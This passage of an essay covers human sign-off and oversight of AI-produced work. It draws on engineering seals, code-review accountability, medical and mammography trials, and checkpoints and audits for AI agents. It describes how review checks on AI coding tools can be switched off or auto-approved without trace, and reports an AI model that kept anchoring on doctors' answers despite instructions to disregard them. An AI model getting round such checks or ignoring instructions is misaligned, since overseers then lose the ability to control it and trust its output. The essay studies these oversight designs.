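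A better argument for keeping reviewers is that they can expose a bad system even when they cannot correct it. The naviHealth staff who objected in 2021 often failed to win more care for their patients, but the public learned about the targets from former employees and internal documents. If the company had automated the whole process, fewer people would have known enough to object. This benefit depends on protecting people who speak out. Most of the former employees who talked to STAT asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

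## Signing off machine-made work in engineering and software

The public learned what naviHealth's reviewers were doing only after some of them talked to reporters. By contrast, an engineer who approves the drawings for a bridge signs them, so everyone who relies on them knows who is responsible.

When a named person signs off a piece of work, they certify it and accept responsibility for it, whoever or whatever produced it. Sign-off differs from doing the work, checking it and authorising its release, although one person may do all four. On the pipeline, a welder makes the joint, an inspector compares its image with the standard, and a site manager decides when to open the valve. The engineer who signs the weld record certifies that the weld is fit for use, and will have to defend that judgement if it leaks. The inspector can measure a flaw correctly without judging whether the line is safe,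 and the manager can open the valve because the engineer has signed.

A signature gives people some information about the work and identifies who must answer for it. The signer is still responsible even if they never looked at the work.

### Responsible charge

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, who may seal (stamp and sign) only work for which they were in "responsible charge". *Responsible Charge*, by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), quotes the model law of NCEES, the national council for engineering and surveying examiners, which defines the term as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. NSPE adds that the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and that reviewing drawings that somebody else has prepared is not enough. Engineers call sealing other people's drawings "plan-stamping", and NSPE considers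 it unethical.

According to NSPE's *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), an engineer who seals a drawing claims that they had responsible charge of the work and that it is competent and meets the standard of care. That standard is the care and skill other engineers would ordinarily use in similar circumstances, so the seal does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The engineer is liable only for the work the seal clearly covers, but within that work their authority over public safety overrides even their employer's.

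Limiting each seal to part of a project can leave gaps in responsibility. Murphy's *Responsible Charge* describes a review of plans for a precast concrete multi-storey car park. The engineer of record accepted responsibility only up to the tops of the footings and piers. The manufacturer's engineer accepted responsibility for the concrete components but not for the system they formed. Nobody was in responsible charge of the whole structure until the reviewers noticed. No AI was involved, and each engineer had limited their responsibility in a fairly common way.

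### What engineering bodies say about AI

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board ruled on an engineer who used AI for two jobs. The case is one of five new ones announced in NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025). Engineer A, who had lost the help of a retired mentor, used AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, then checked its key facts against professional journals. The engineer also used an unfamiliar AI tool to design changes to groundwater infrastructure, but gave those plans only a cursory review before sealing them. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

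The board accepted the use of AI in both jobs. It held that the report stayed under the engineer's direction and control because the engineer had reviewed it thoroughly. However, the engineer had wrongly uploaded the client's information without permission and left out technical citations. The board found that sealing the plans was unethical because the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of them. It compared the software to an engineering intern, whose supervisor sets the guidelines and constraints for a solution and then challenges the result.

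The ruling is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, the board says AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client. In its conclusion, it says the engineer was not obliged to do so unless the contract required it, though it recommends considering disclosure.

Other bodies also allow AI but leave responsibility with the engineer. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) gives the same reason as IBM's slide, that AI "cannot be held accountable". In Europe, *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues, 2026) says that responsibility for signing off is personal and "cannot be delegated to tools or systems". It recommends matching the checks to the risk, from a basic review of reformatted text to independent review of anything that affects safety or formal sign-off.

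NCEES (2025) adopted a position statement under which engineers must independently check AI output before using it. The statement is not itself law. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to engineers in January 2026 with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which explains that Idaho has not adopted it into law or rule. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that its existing rules covered AI software adequately.

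The *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, require an engineer to verify all data that goes into an AI system, keep detailed records and be able to reproduce the output without AI. The last requirement is easy to meet for one beam but much harder if the system has compared 10,000 layouts for a building. An engineer could confirm that the chosen layout is safe without being able to repeat the search, and the board does not say whether that would be enough.

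### A beam that passes every code check

Suppose an engineer receives an AI-generated design for a steel beam in an office building. The beam is 8 metres long, rests on a support at each end and carries a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The floor weighs 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre. For people and furniture, the design assumes an ordinary office load of 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre. But the client will fill the room with paper records, so the design should have allowed for 7.5 kilonewtons per square metre.

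A designer multiplies each load by a safety factor, here 1.35 for the floor and 1.5 for what stands on it. The load on each metre of the beam is then

w = 3 × (1.35 × 3.5 + 1.5 × q),

and the greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load is trying to bend the beam, is w × 8²/8. Suppose the code allows this beam 240 kilonewton-metres.

| | Office, as assumed | Archive, as planned |
|---|---|---|
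| Load on the floor, q | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Load per metre of beam | 25.4 | 47.9 |
| Greatest bending moment | 203 | 383 |
| Share of the permitted moment | 85% | 160% |

The design is correct for an office, and a program that checks it against the code will pass it. In the archive, the full shelves and the floor would produce a moment of 264, which would overload the beam even without the safety factors on the loads.

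| Check | Would it reveal the error? |
|---|---|
| Running the code checks again | No, because they use the same load |
| A detailed computer model of the building's frame | No, if it takes its loads from the design |
| A hand calculation from the loads in the design | No, it would confirm the figure of 203 |
| A hand calculation from the client's brief | Yes, if the brief mentions the archive |
| A second AI model that reviews the finished design | Probably not, unless it asks what the room is for |
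| A second AI model that works from the brief alone | Perhaps, though it might also assume an office |
| Asking the client what will stand on the floor | Yes |

An engineer could run the first three checks, get the same answer each time and feel much more confident, even though none of those checks tests the load. In the terms used by Cortis and colleagues, the beam passes verification, which checks that the work is correct, but fails validation, which confirms that it suits its purpose.

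Redoing a calculation from scratch can reveal a wrong assumption. *The imperative need to develop guidelines to manage human versus machine intelligence* (Kennedy and Philbin, 2018) describes a retired professor who was co-signing his daughter's mortgage and thought the monthly payment was too high. The loan officer had once calculated payments by hand, but trusted the bank's program. The professor worked out the payment himself and got a lower figure. The program's arithmetic may have been correct, but because he was in his 70s, it had added almost $600 a month for life insurance that nobody had requested.

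People can overlook a very large error in a source they trust. Kennedy and Philbin also cite a 2000 study in which Kennedy and Whittaker interviewed engineers about their companies' manuals. One design standard had two charts of test pressures, one in imperial units and one in metric. The metric pressures were 100 times too high and would have caused a catastrophic failure if anyone had used them. The standard was in circulation for about ten years, and none of the engineers questioned could explain why nobody had noticed the error.

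A second model helps most if it is likely to make different mistakes. For the more demanding categories of check on British roads and bridges, the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises checkers not to use the language model the designer used, or any tool built on it. Companies need to find out which model their software uses, because two products with different names may use the same one. The institution also rejects language models as independent checkers, because it thinks they lack the experience and grasp of context needed to notice subtle but serious mistakes. The error in the beam's load is of that kind, since nothing in the calculations looks wrong.

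North Carolina's rule on verifying data might not have helped either. The system assumed the figure of 2.5, so an engineer could verify every input and still miss it. The rule on reproducing the output is more useful here, because an engineer who designs the beam again has to choose a load and may then ask what the room is for.

The case also gives NSPE a good reason to insist that engineers be involved from the beginning. An engineer who met the client before anyone designed the floor would probably have heard about the archive, while one who sees only the finished calculations has no obvious reason to ask. If the second engineer seals the design, that engineer must still answer for it. According to Cortis and colleagues, using AI does not "transfer liability".

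The law in many jurisdictions requires "competent persons" to carry out design, and the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* advises firms to consider whether they meet that requirement when AI does the work. It suggests having a senior engineer review AI designs, and keeping the tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown that they understand the process themselves.

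### Code without a seal

Most programmers have neither a professional licence nor a seal to sign off their work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would still not cover most of the software that AI now writes.

At the leading AI laboratories, AI writes most of the code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that this was true of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure does not measure sign-off, because a person can steer a change by describing the result they want without reading the code, and a reviewer can closely read and approve a change they did not contribute to.

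In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. A senior engineer is more likely to recognise a bad change and has more authority to stop it. But if ten engineers each submit six changes a day and each change takes 15 minutes to review, one senior engineer would need 15 hours a day to review them all. The rule also depends on a supply of senior engineers, which could shrink if programmers learn less when they hand their work to AI. And unless the senior engineer then answers for the change, the approval authorises its release but isn't sign-off in the full sense.

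In *Where Accountability Lives* (August 2026, revised September), Farrag and Saber examined where software projects record such responsibility. They collected 121 items, including the documentation of four AI coding tools (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed a code change through nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the code. At each step they asked who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

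The providers' terms generally make users responsible for the output, and several explicitly require users to check it. But Farrag and Saber found no record at any step that would show a user had done so. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review, but not what they examined or whether they approved the change or only commented. GitHub keeps the entry for 180 days. A user who reads a change carefully and merges it (adds it to the shared code) without submitting a review may leave no record of having read it.

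The coding tool Cursor presents the clearest conflict. Its terms make users "responsible for evaluating" its suggestions, but it also sells a product that assesses the risk of a change and can approve the change itself if the risk is below a limit the user has set. The record of that approval looks the same as a person's, so nobody can tell from it whether a person made the judgement, though the user may still be answerable under the contract.

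Farrag and Saber also listed 18 ways of checking a change, 15 of which block the work until the check is done. Users or administrators can switch off, leave off or sometimes bypass 13 of those 15. Even a compulsory check may require very little. By default, a person must click a button before GitHub runs automated workflows on an agent's proposed change, but they can click it without reading the code.

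The study covers what companies published, not what programmers do. Claims that something is missing are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber made eight such claims about particular steps, and later readings of the documents refuted five. Their broader finding, that nothing records whether the user checked, was not tested in the same way, though they found no exception and a further reading of the tools' documentation found none either. A company could also keep good records outside these tools.

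North Carolina's engineering board tells engineers to keep calculations, inputs and outputs so that they can demonstrate responsible charge. A programmer who kept similar records would have evidence of checking the work, which a logged approval doesn't provide.

### When output outgrows reading time

A signature says something about the work only if the signer is less likely to sign bad work than good work. Suppose a share d of code changes are defective, and a reviewer signs a share m of the defective changes and a share a of the sound ones. The chance that a signed change is defective is then

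d × m / [d × m + (1 − d) × a].

If m and a are equal, this is simply d, and the signature has told us nothing about the code.

Suppose 5% of changes are defective, and a reviewer signs 30% of the defective changes they read and 98% of the sound ones. If the reviewer reads everything, only 1.6% of signed changes are defective. Now suppose AI agents write 18,000 lines a day, while the reviewer can read 300 lines an hour for six hours, or a tenth of the output. If the reviewer signs the rest unread, 4.7% of signed changes are defective, barely below the 5% before review. The reviewer's contribution to the outcome is also very small, even though their name is still on every signed change.

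Reading everything leaves the whole judgement to a person, including whether the code should exist. It is also less thorough at finding defects than it sounds. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Bacchelli and Bird, who sorted 570 code-review comments at Microsoft and found that 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. The study was done long before AI agents, and it counted comments, not the share of defects that reviewers caught. Reading probably does help, since McIntosh and colleagues found in three open-source projects that parts of the software had more defects after release when reviewers had participated little in reviewing their changes, although other differences between those parts may explain some of this.

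Sampling gives a good estimate of how often code is bad, but it can easily miss a single disastrous change. A reviewer who reads 100 of 2,000 changes at random has a 5% chance of seeing any particular one. The odds improve if the reviewer concentrates on changes that affect payments or safety, as Cortis and colleagues' risk levels would suggest. A person still has to decide which changes are risky and how many defects are tolerable in the ones nobody reads.

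Automated tests can run on every change, so they aren't limited by how much time people have to read code. But they cover only the situations somebody thought to include, as the beam's code checks did. If the same AI system writes the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. A person has to judge whether the tests describe what users need, which may take less time than reading the code but requires more knowledge of the users.

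Machine-checked proof goes further than testing. Somebody states exactly what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program does it for every permitted input. The reviewer needs to read the statement but not the proof. If the statement only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a proof that the beam can carry 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre, however the furniture is arranged, could be sound and still not protect anyone in the archive, where the load is greater.

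All these methods except reading everything let a person approve code that nobody has read. The signer can then honestly certify the requirements, the choice of checks and the remaining risk, but not each line. An engineer's seal is a precedent for this limited signature, because it covers only the work it clearly identifies. The danger, as in Murphy's car park, is that nobody may be in charge of the whole program, even if one engineer signs for the requirements, another for the tests and a third for the release.

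## Designs that keep human judgement working

Someone who signs off on a weld or a program's tests still has to use good judgement when they can see a machine's answer. Training alone is not enough, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed flawed advice. Designers can also change what people see, when they see it and which cases reach them.

### Judging first

In this design, the engineer records "cracked" or "sound" before seeing the software's mark. This order is meant to reduce anchoring, in which an early answer pulls later judgements towards it. *First Impressions* (2026) measured the effect with AI summaries of product reviews. The summaries shifted people's attitudes more when people read them before other users' reviews than after. The users' reviews had about the same influence in either position.

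The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's quick judgement. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either.

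| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than without any AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. This trade-off is worthwhile only if following the AI's errors does more harm than ignoring its good advice.

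The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Participants found them more complex than the ordinary designs. On the harder task, which also required choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work clearly benefited when the AI was wrong.

Judging first can also reduce accuracy if the machine is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered alone first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors had good reason to follow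 it. The researchers did not plant errors in its answers, although the main reason to judge first is to protect against the machine's errors.

The AI in the trial also anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. Telling the model to disregard the doctor's answers did not always work. Designers should therefore have the software finish its assessment before it receives the engineer's.

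People also need enough time to form their own judgement before they consult the machine. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write a reasoned decision. People who started without a chatbot wrote better essays than those who had one from the beginning when they had 30 minutes, but worse ones when they had ten. An engineer with 29 seconds per weld may have too little time to benefit from judging first.

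A stricter version never shows the person the machine's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, have a person and an AI judge each case separately and accept any answer they agree on. If they disagree, a second person, also without advice, decides. If people are right with probability p, the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, the method is right with probability

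pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q.

An engineer and a software system can each judge separately whether a weld is sound, with a second engineer deciding when they disagree. If each engineer is right 85% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final decision is right about 95% of the time, and the second engineer is needed for 22% of welds.

Real errors are not independent. Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake reviews. The method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

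| When the person and the AI disagreed | People given advice | Second person deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with the AI's answer when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The method was more accurate overall than advice because the AI was right 77% of the time and people given advice stuck to their own answers too often. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than advice, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. It is therefore better at correcting people's reluctance to change their answers than at correcting automation bias. The comparison also used a computer to combine answers people had already given, and a second person who knows there is a dispute might judge differently.

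### Warnings about particular cases

An engineer who can't examine every weld closely might benefit from a warning about which of the software's answers to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested such warnings with 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating (in traffic-light colours) averaged from three language models of different families.

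Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference on the three sound recommendations, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, so it can't show which of them helped.

Warnings would probably work less well in daily use, where errors are much rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

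| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Share of red lights that are justified |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the trial | 89% |
| 1 in 20 | 30% |
| 1 in 500 | 1.6% |

Physicians who find that nearly every red light is a false alarm will soon stop looking at them. The hospital could make the light turn red less often, but then more wrong recommendations would show green. A green light on a wrong recommendation may be worse than no light, because it gives the physician another reason not to check. Using models from different families reduces the risk of wrong recommendations showing green only if the models make different mistakes.

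### Evidence instead of a verdict

In the meal experiment, the people who chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong had all received explanations of its answers. Many designers had hoped that such explanations would help people catch a machine's errors. Buçinca and colleagues think that most people won't make the effort to check each explanation, and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

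Explanations can also make people neglect what only they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this effect in a simulated hiring task where people could have information about applicants that the AI lacked. This is a serious drawback because that knowledge is one of the best reasons to keep a person involved.

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person chooses a hypothesis, and the system provides evidence for and against it, without necessarily recommending anything. For example, an engineer who suspects that a dark line on the image is a crack might ask the software about it. The software could show that the line is as thin and sharp as most cracks, but also that it continues into the plate beside the weld, as a scratch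 on the film would. As in coactive design, the engineer can direct the software's work and has evidence to reason from.

Two tests of this idea had different results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people decided more accurately and relied less on the AI with this design than with recommendations, although they ignored good evidence slightly more often. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who received evidence for and against were slower and no more accurate, and many engaged with the evidence only superficially. Removing the recommendation doesn't guarantee that people will think about the evidence, since they can just count the points on each side.

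Ordinary explanations may help experts who can check them. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with help from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. The steps give a radiologist more to check against the scan than a list does. Offering several options is therefore not enough to make people weigh them.

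### Sending each case to the better judge

All the designs so far have a person look at every case. Routing sends some cases to the machine and others to people, so that each handles the cases they do best. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the system on past cases to predict which ones the person will handle better than the machine, and it hands over only those.

This differs from handing over every case the machine is unsure about. Suppose 1,000 welds fall into three kinds.

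| Kind of weld | Number | Software right | Engineer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pipe, clear image | 700 | 97% | 90% |
| Thin-walled pipe, clear image | 200 | 75% | 88% |
| Blurred image | 100 | 65% | 60% |

The software alone would judge 894 of the 1,000 welds correctly, and the engineer alone 866. If the software hands the engineer both the thin-walled pipe and the blurred images, on which it often fails, the total is 915. If it hands over only the thin-walled pipe, the total is 920, because the engineer is even worse than the software at judging blurred images. It is probably best to scan those welds again. The engineer also has 144 seconds for each of the 200 welds in an eight-hour shift, instead of 29 seconds for each of 1,000.

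Routing avoids part of the problem behind the break-even rule, because the engineer cannot overrule the software's right answers on ordinary pipe. But the company must keep records of both the engineer's and the software's errors, and update them as either changes. The engineer also gets only difficult welds, which may be more tiring, and loses practice on ordinary ones.

The largest trial of routing is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which included almost 106,000 women in Sweden. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). This is simpler than learning to defer,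 because the system did not estimate how well the radiologists would do.

The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms, but radiologists were told to display the marks only at the end of their own reading. The trial therefore combined routing with a form of judging first, although radiologists could see the risk score from the start.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of these cancers.

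| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In one trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher, but the reduction could be due to chance.

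Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. All 65 count as successes in the sensitivity figure. Reassuringly, most of the additional cancers were invasive, and the least aggressive type of early cancer did not increase.

The trial can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks and scores. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares it with two other prospective trials, one in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and one in which it supported a single radiologist. Both of those trials found at least about as many cancers with AI as without it, but according to the review, the three results shouldn't be averaged because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

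### Practice and planted errors

The Swedish radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. They therefore kept reading without AI about half the time, which may have preserved their skills. A clinic that uses AI in every session might get worse results after a few years.

Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The pipeline engineer could inspect one batch a week without the software's marks. The company could then run the software on the same batch before releasing the welds, so the practice would take extra time but wouldn't reduce safety. The evidence for this design is mostly indirect, from studies of how skills fade, and it doesn't show how much practice is enough.

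Practice preserves an ability, but the engineer may still not use it when the software is running. Researchers can measure this by planting errors, as in the mammogram study from *Augmentation or erosion?*, and employers can do the same at work. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. On the pipeline, the software could occasionally show the engineer an unmarked image of a weld known to be cracked, then reveal the test as soon as the engineer responds.

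Planted errors could also make real ones easier to catch. An engineer who normally sees about three cracks a week in unmarked images would see about eight if an average of one a working day were planted, and would get immediate feedback on the planted ones.

The results take a long time to become reliable. If the engineer catches 12 of 20 planted cracks in a month, the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. After a year, 150 catches out of 250 would narrow the range to between 54% and 66%. A company that disciplined engineers over one bad month would mostly punish them for bad luck, and would encourage them to reject sound welds.

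Planted errors are riskier in medicine, where a false recommendation about a real patient could lead to the wrong treatment if the system failed to withdraw it in time. A hospital could avoid this by planting old cases with known outcomes instead of changing the advice on current ones.

### Checkpoints for AI agents

An AI agent may take too many steps for a person to approve each one, so one solution is to require approval only for irreversible steps. Singapore adopted this approach in a framework for AI agents launched on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents there. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework advises organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, especially for irreversible actions such as payments. It also recommends limiting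 an agent's autonomy and restricting it to approved services, which should reduce the number of decisions that need a person.

Checkpoints are meant to reduce approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Reading each request for a minute would take over three hours a day, and the reviewer would find a harmful one about once a week. A reviewer who approved everything unread would save that time and still be right 99.9% of the time. If only eight of the 200 steps are irreversible and only those need approval, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than half the time.

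Deciding which steps are irreversible is difficult. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but sending an email to a customer isn't, even if the email seems trivial. If the agent classifies its own steps, it can mistake an irreversible step for a reversible one and proceed without approval. Reversible steps can also lead to an irreversible mistake. For example, an agent might copy the wrong account number into a supplier's record on Monday and request approval on Friday for a payment that looks normal. The approver needs to see the amount and where the account number came from.

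Asking reviewers the right question at a checkpoint can also reduce overreliance on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most without making the work feel harder, and combining the two exercises brought no further benefit. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful.

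Asking people about assumptions might have exposed the problem with the AI-designed beam, which was strong enough for an office but not for an archive. However, people who must answer the same question 50 times a day could tire of it just as they tire of an "approve" button.

### From single cases to rules

When a machine handles more cases than anyone can read, people can oversee its rules instead of each decision. They set the threshold at which the machine clears a case, audit a random sample of the cleared cases, and stop the system if its performance gets worse.

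An audit needs a stopping rule chosen in advance. Suppose 1 in 500 of the welds that the software clears is normally cracked. Each week the company thoroughly examines 300 cleared welds, and it stops the software if at least three are cracked. A normal week would trigger a stop only about 2% of the time. If the rate of cracks rose to 1 in 100, one audit would detect the change 58% of the time, and at least one of two audits would detect it 82% of the time. Without the rule, managers under pressure to finish the pipeline could dismiss three cracks as bad luck.

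Whoever runs the audit also needs the authority to stop the software, and the company needs engineers who can still inspect welds without it. Without those engineers, stopping the software means stopping the pipeline, and people will hesitate to do it.

In a Spanish breast-screening trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two ways of reading the same 31,301 women's images. One was standard double reading. In the other, AI cleared low-risk images without any radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI-supported method reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 31 more cancers. Recalls for further tests also rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set.

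In Sweden, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Under the Spanish method, many women would get a result that no person had checked. Most would never notice a difference. But if the AI clears a woman who has cancer, nobody has had the chance to catch the mistake, and nobody can tell her why her result was clear. The hospital can only tell her that the method finds more cancers on average.

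A right to human review would do little for a woman who is wrongly told that she is healthy, because she has no reason to appeal. Someone who is refused a loan, by contrast, knows about the refusal and can contest it. A better safeguard for her would be an easy way to report a lump or another symptom and have a radiologist look at the image, whatever score the system gave it.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If 2% of women have breast implants and the AI often fails on their images, a random audit of 300 women will include only about six with implants. The auditors would have to sample that group separately, which requires someone to suspect a problem first. A radiologist who reads every image might notice the problem by chance.

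These losses are real, but standard reading would have harmed 31 women by missing their cancers. If the Spanish result holds elsewhere, having a radiologist read every image to preserve personal attention would mean missing more cancers. A clinic could reduce the conflict by having one radiologist read the low-risk images, as in Sweden, but it would save much less work.

### Matching the design to the failure

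The best design depends on whether people defer too much, resist good advice, lose their skills or simply have too much to read.

| Design | Failure it targets | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Anchoring on the machine's answer | Time, and some good advice ignored | Moderate: several randomised experiments with mixed results |
| Separate judgements, with a second person for disagreements | Rejecting correct advice | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases | Moderate: ten datasets, but no live trial |
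| Case-specific warnings | Checking the wrong cases | False alarms, and false reassurance from green lights | Limited: one trial with 72 physicians and unusually frequent errors |
| Evidence for and against | Accepting a verdict without thinking | Slower decisions | Weak: two experiments that disagree |
| Routing | Too many cases for careful review | Records of both parties' errors, and harder work for people | Strong for breast screening |
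| Regular unaided practice | Deskilling | Working time | Indirect: studies of how skills fade |
| Planted errors | Declining vigilance that nobody notices | Working time, trust and the risk of a test causing harm | Good for measuring vigilance, limited for improving it |
| Checkpoints for irreversible steps | Approval fatigue | Mistakes that build up between checkpoints | Limited: mainly official guidance and reasoning |
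| Thresholds, audits and power to stop | More output than anyone can read | No person sees some individuals' cases | Promising in one large screening trial, but with more recalls |
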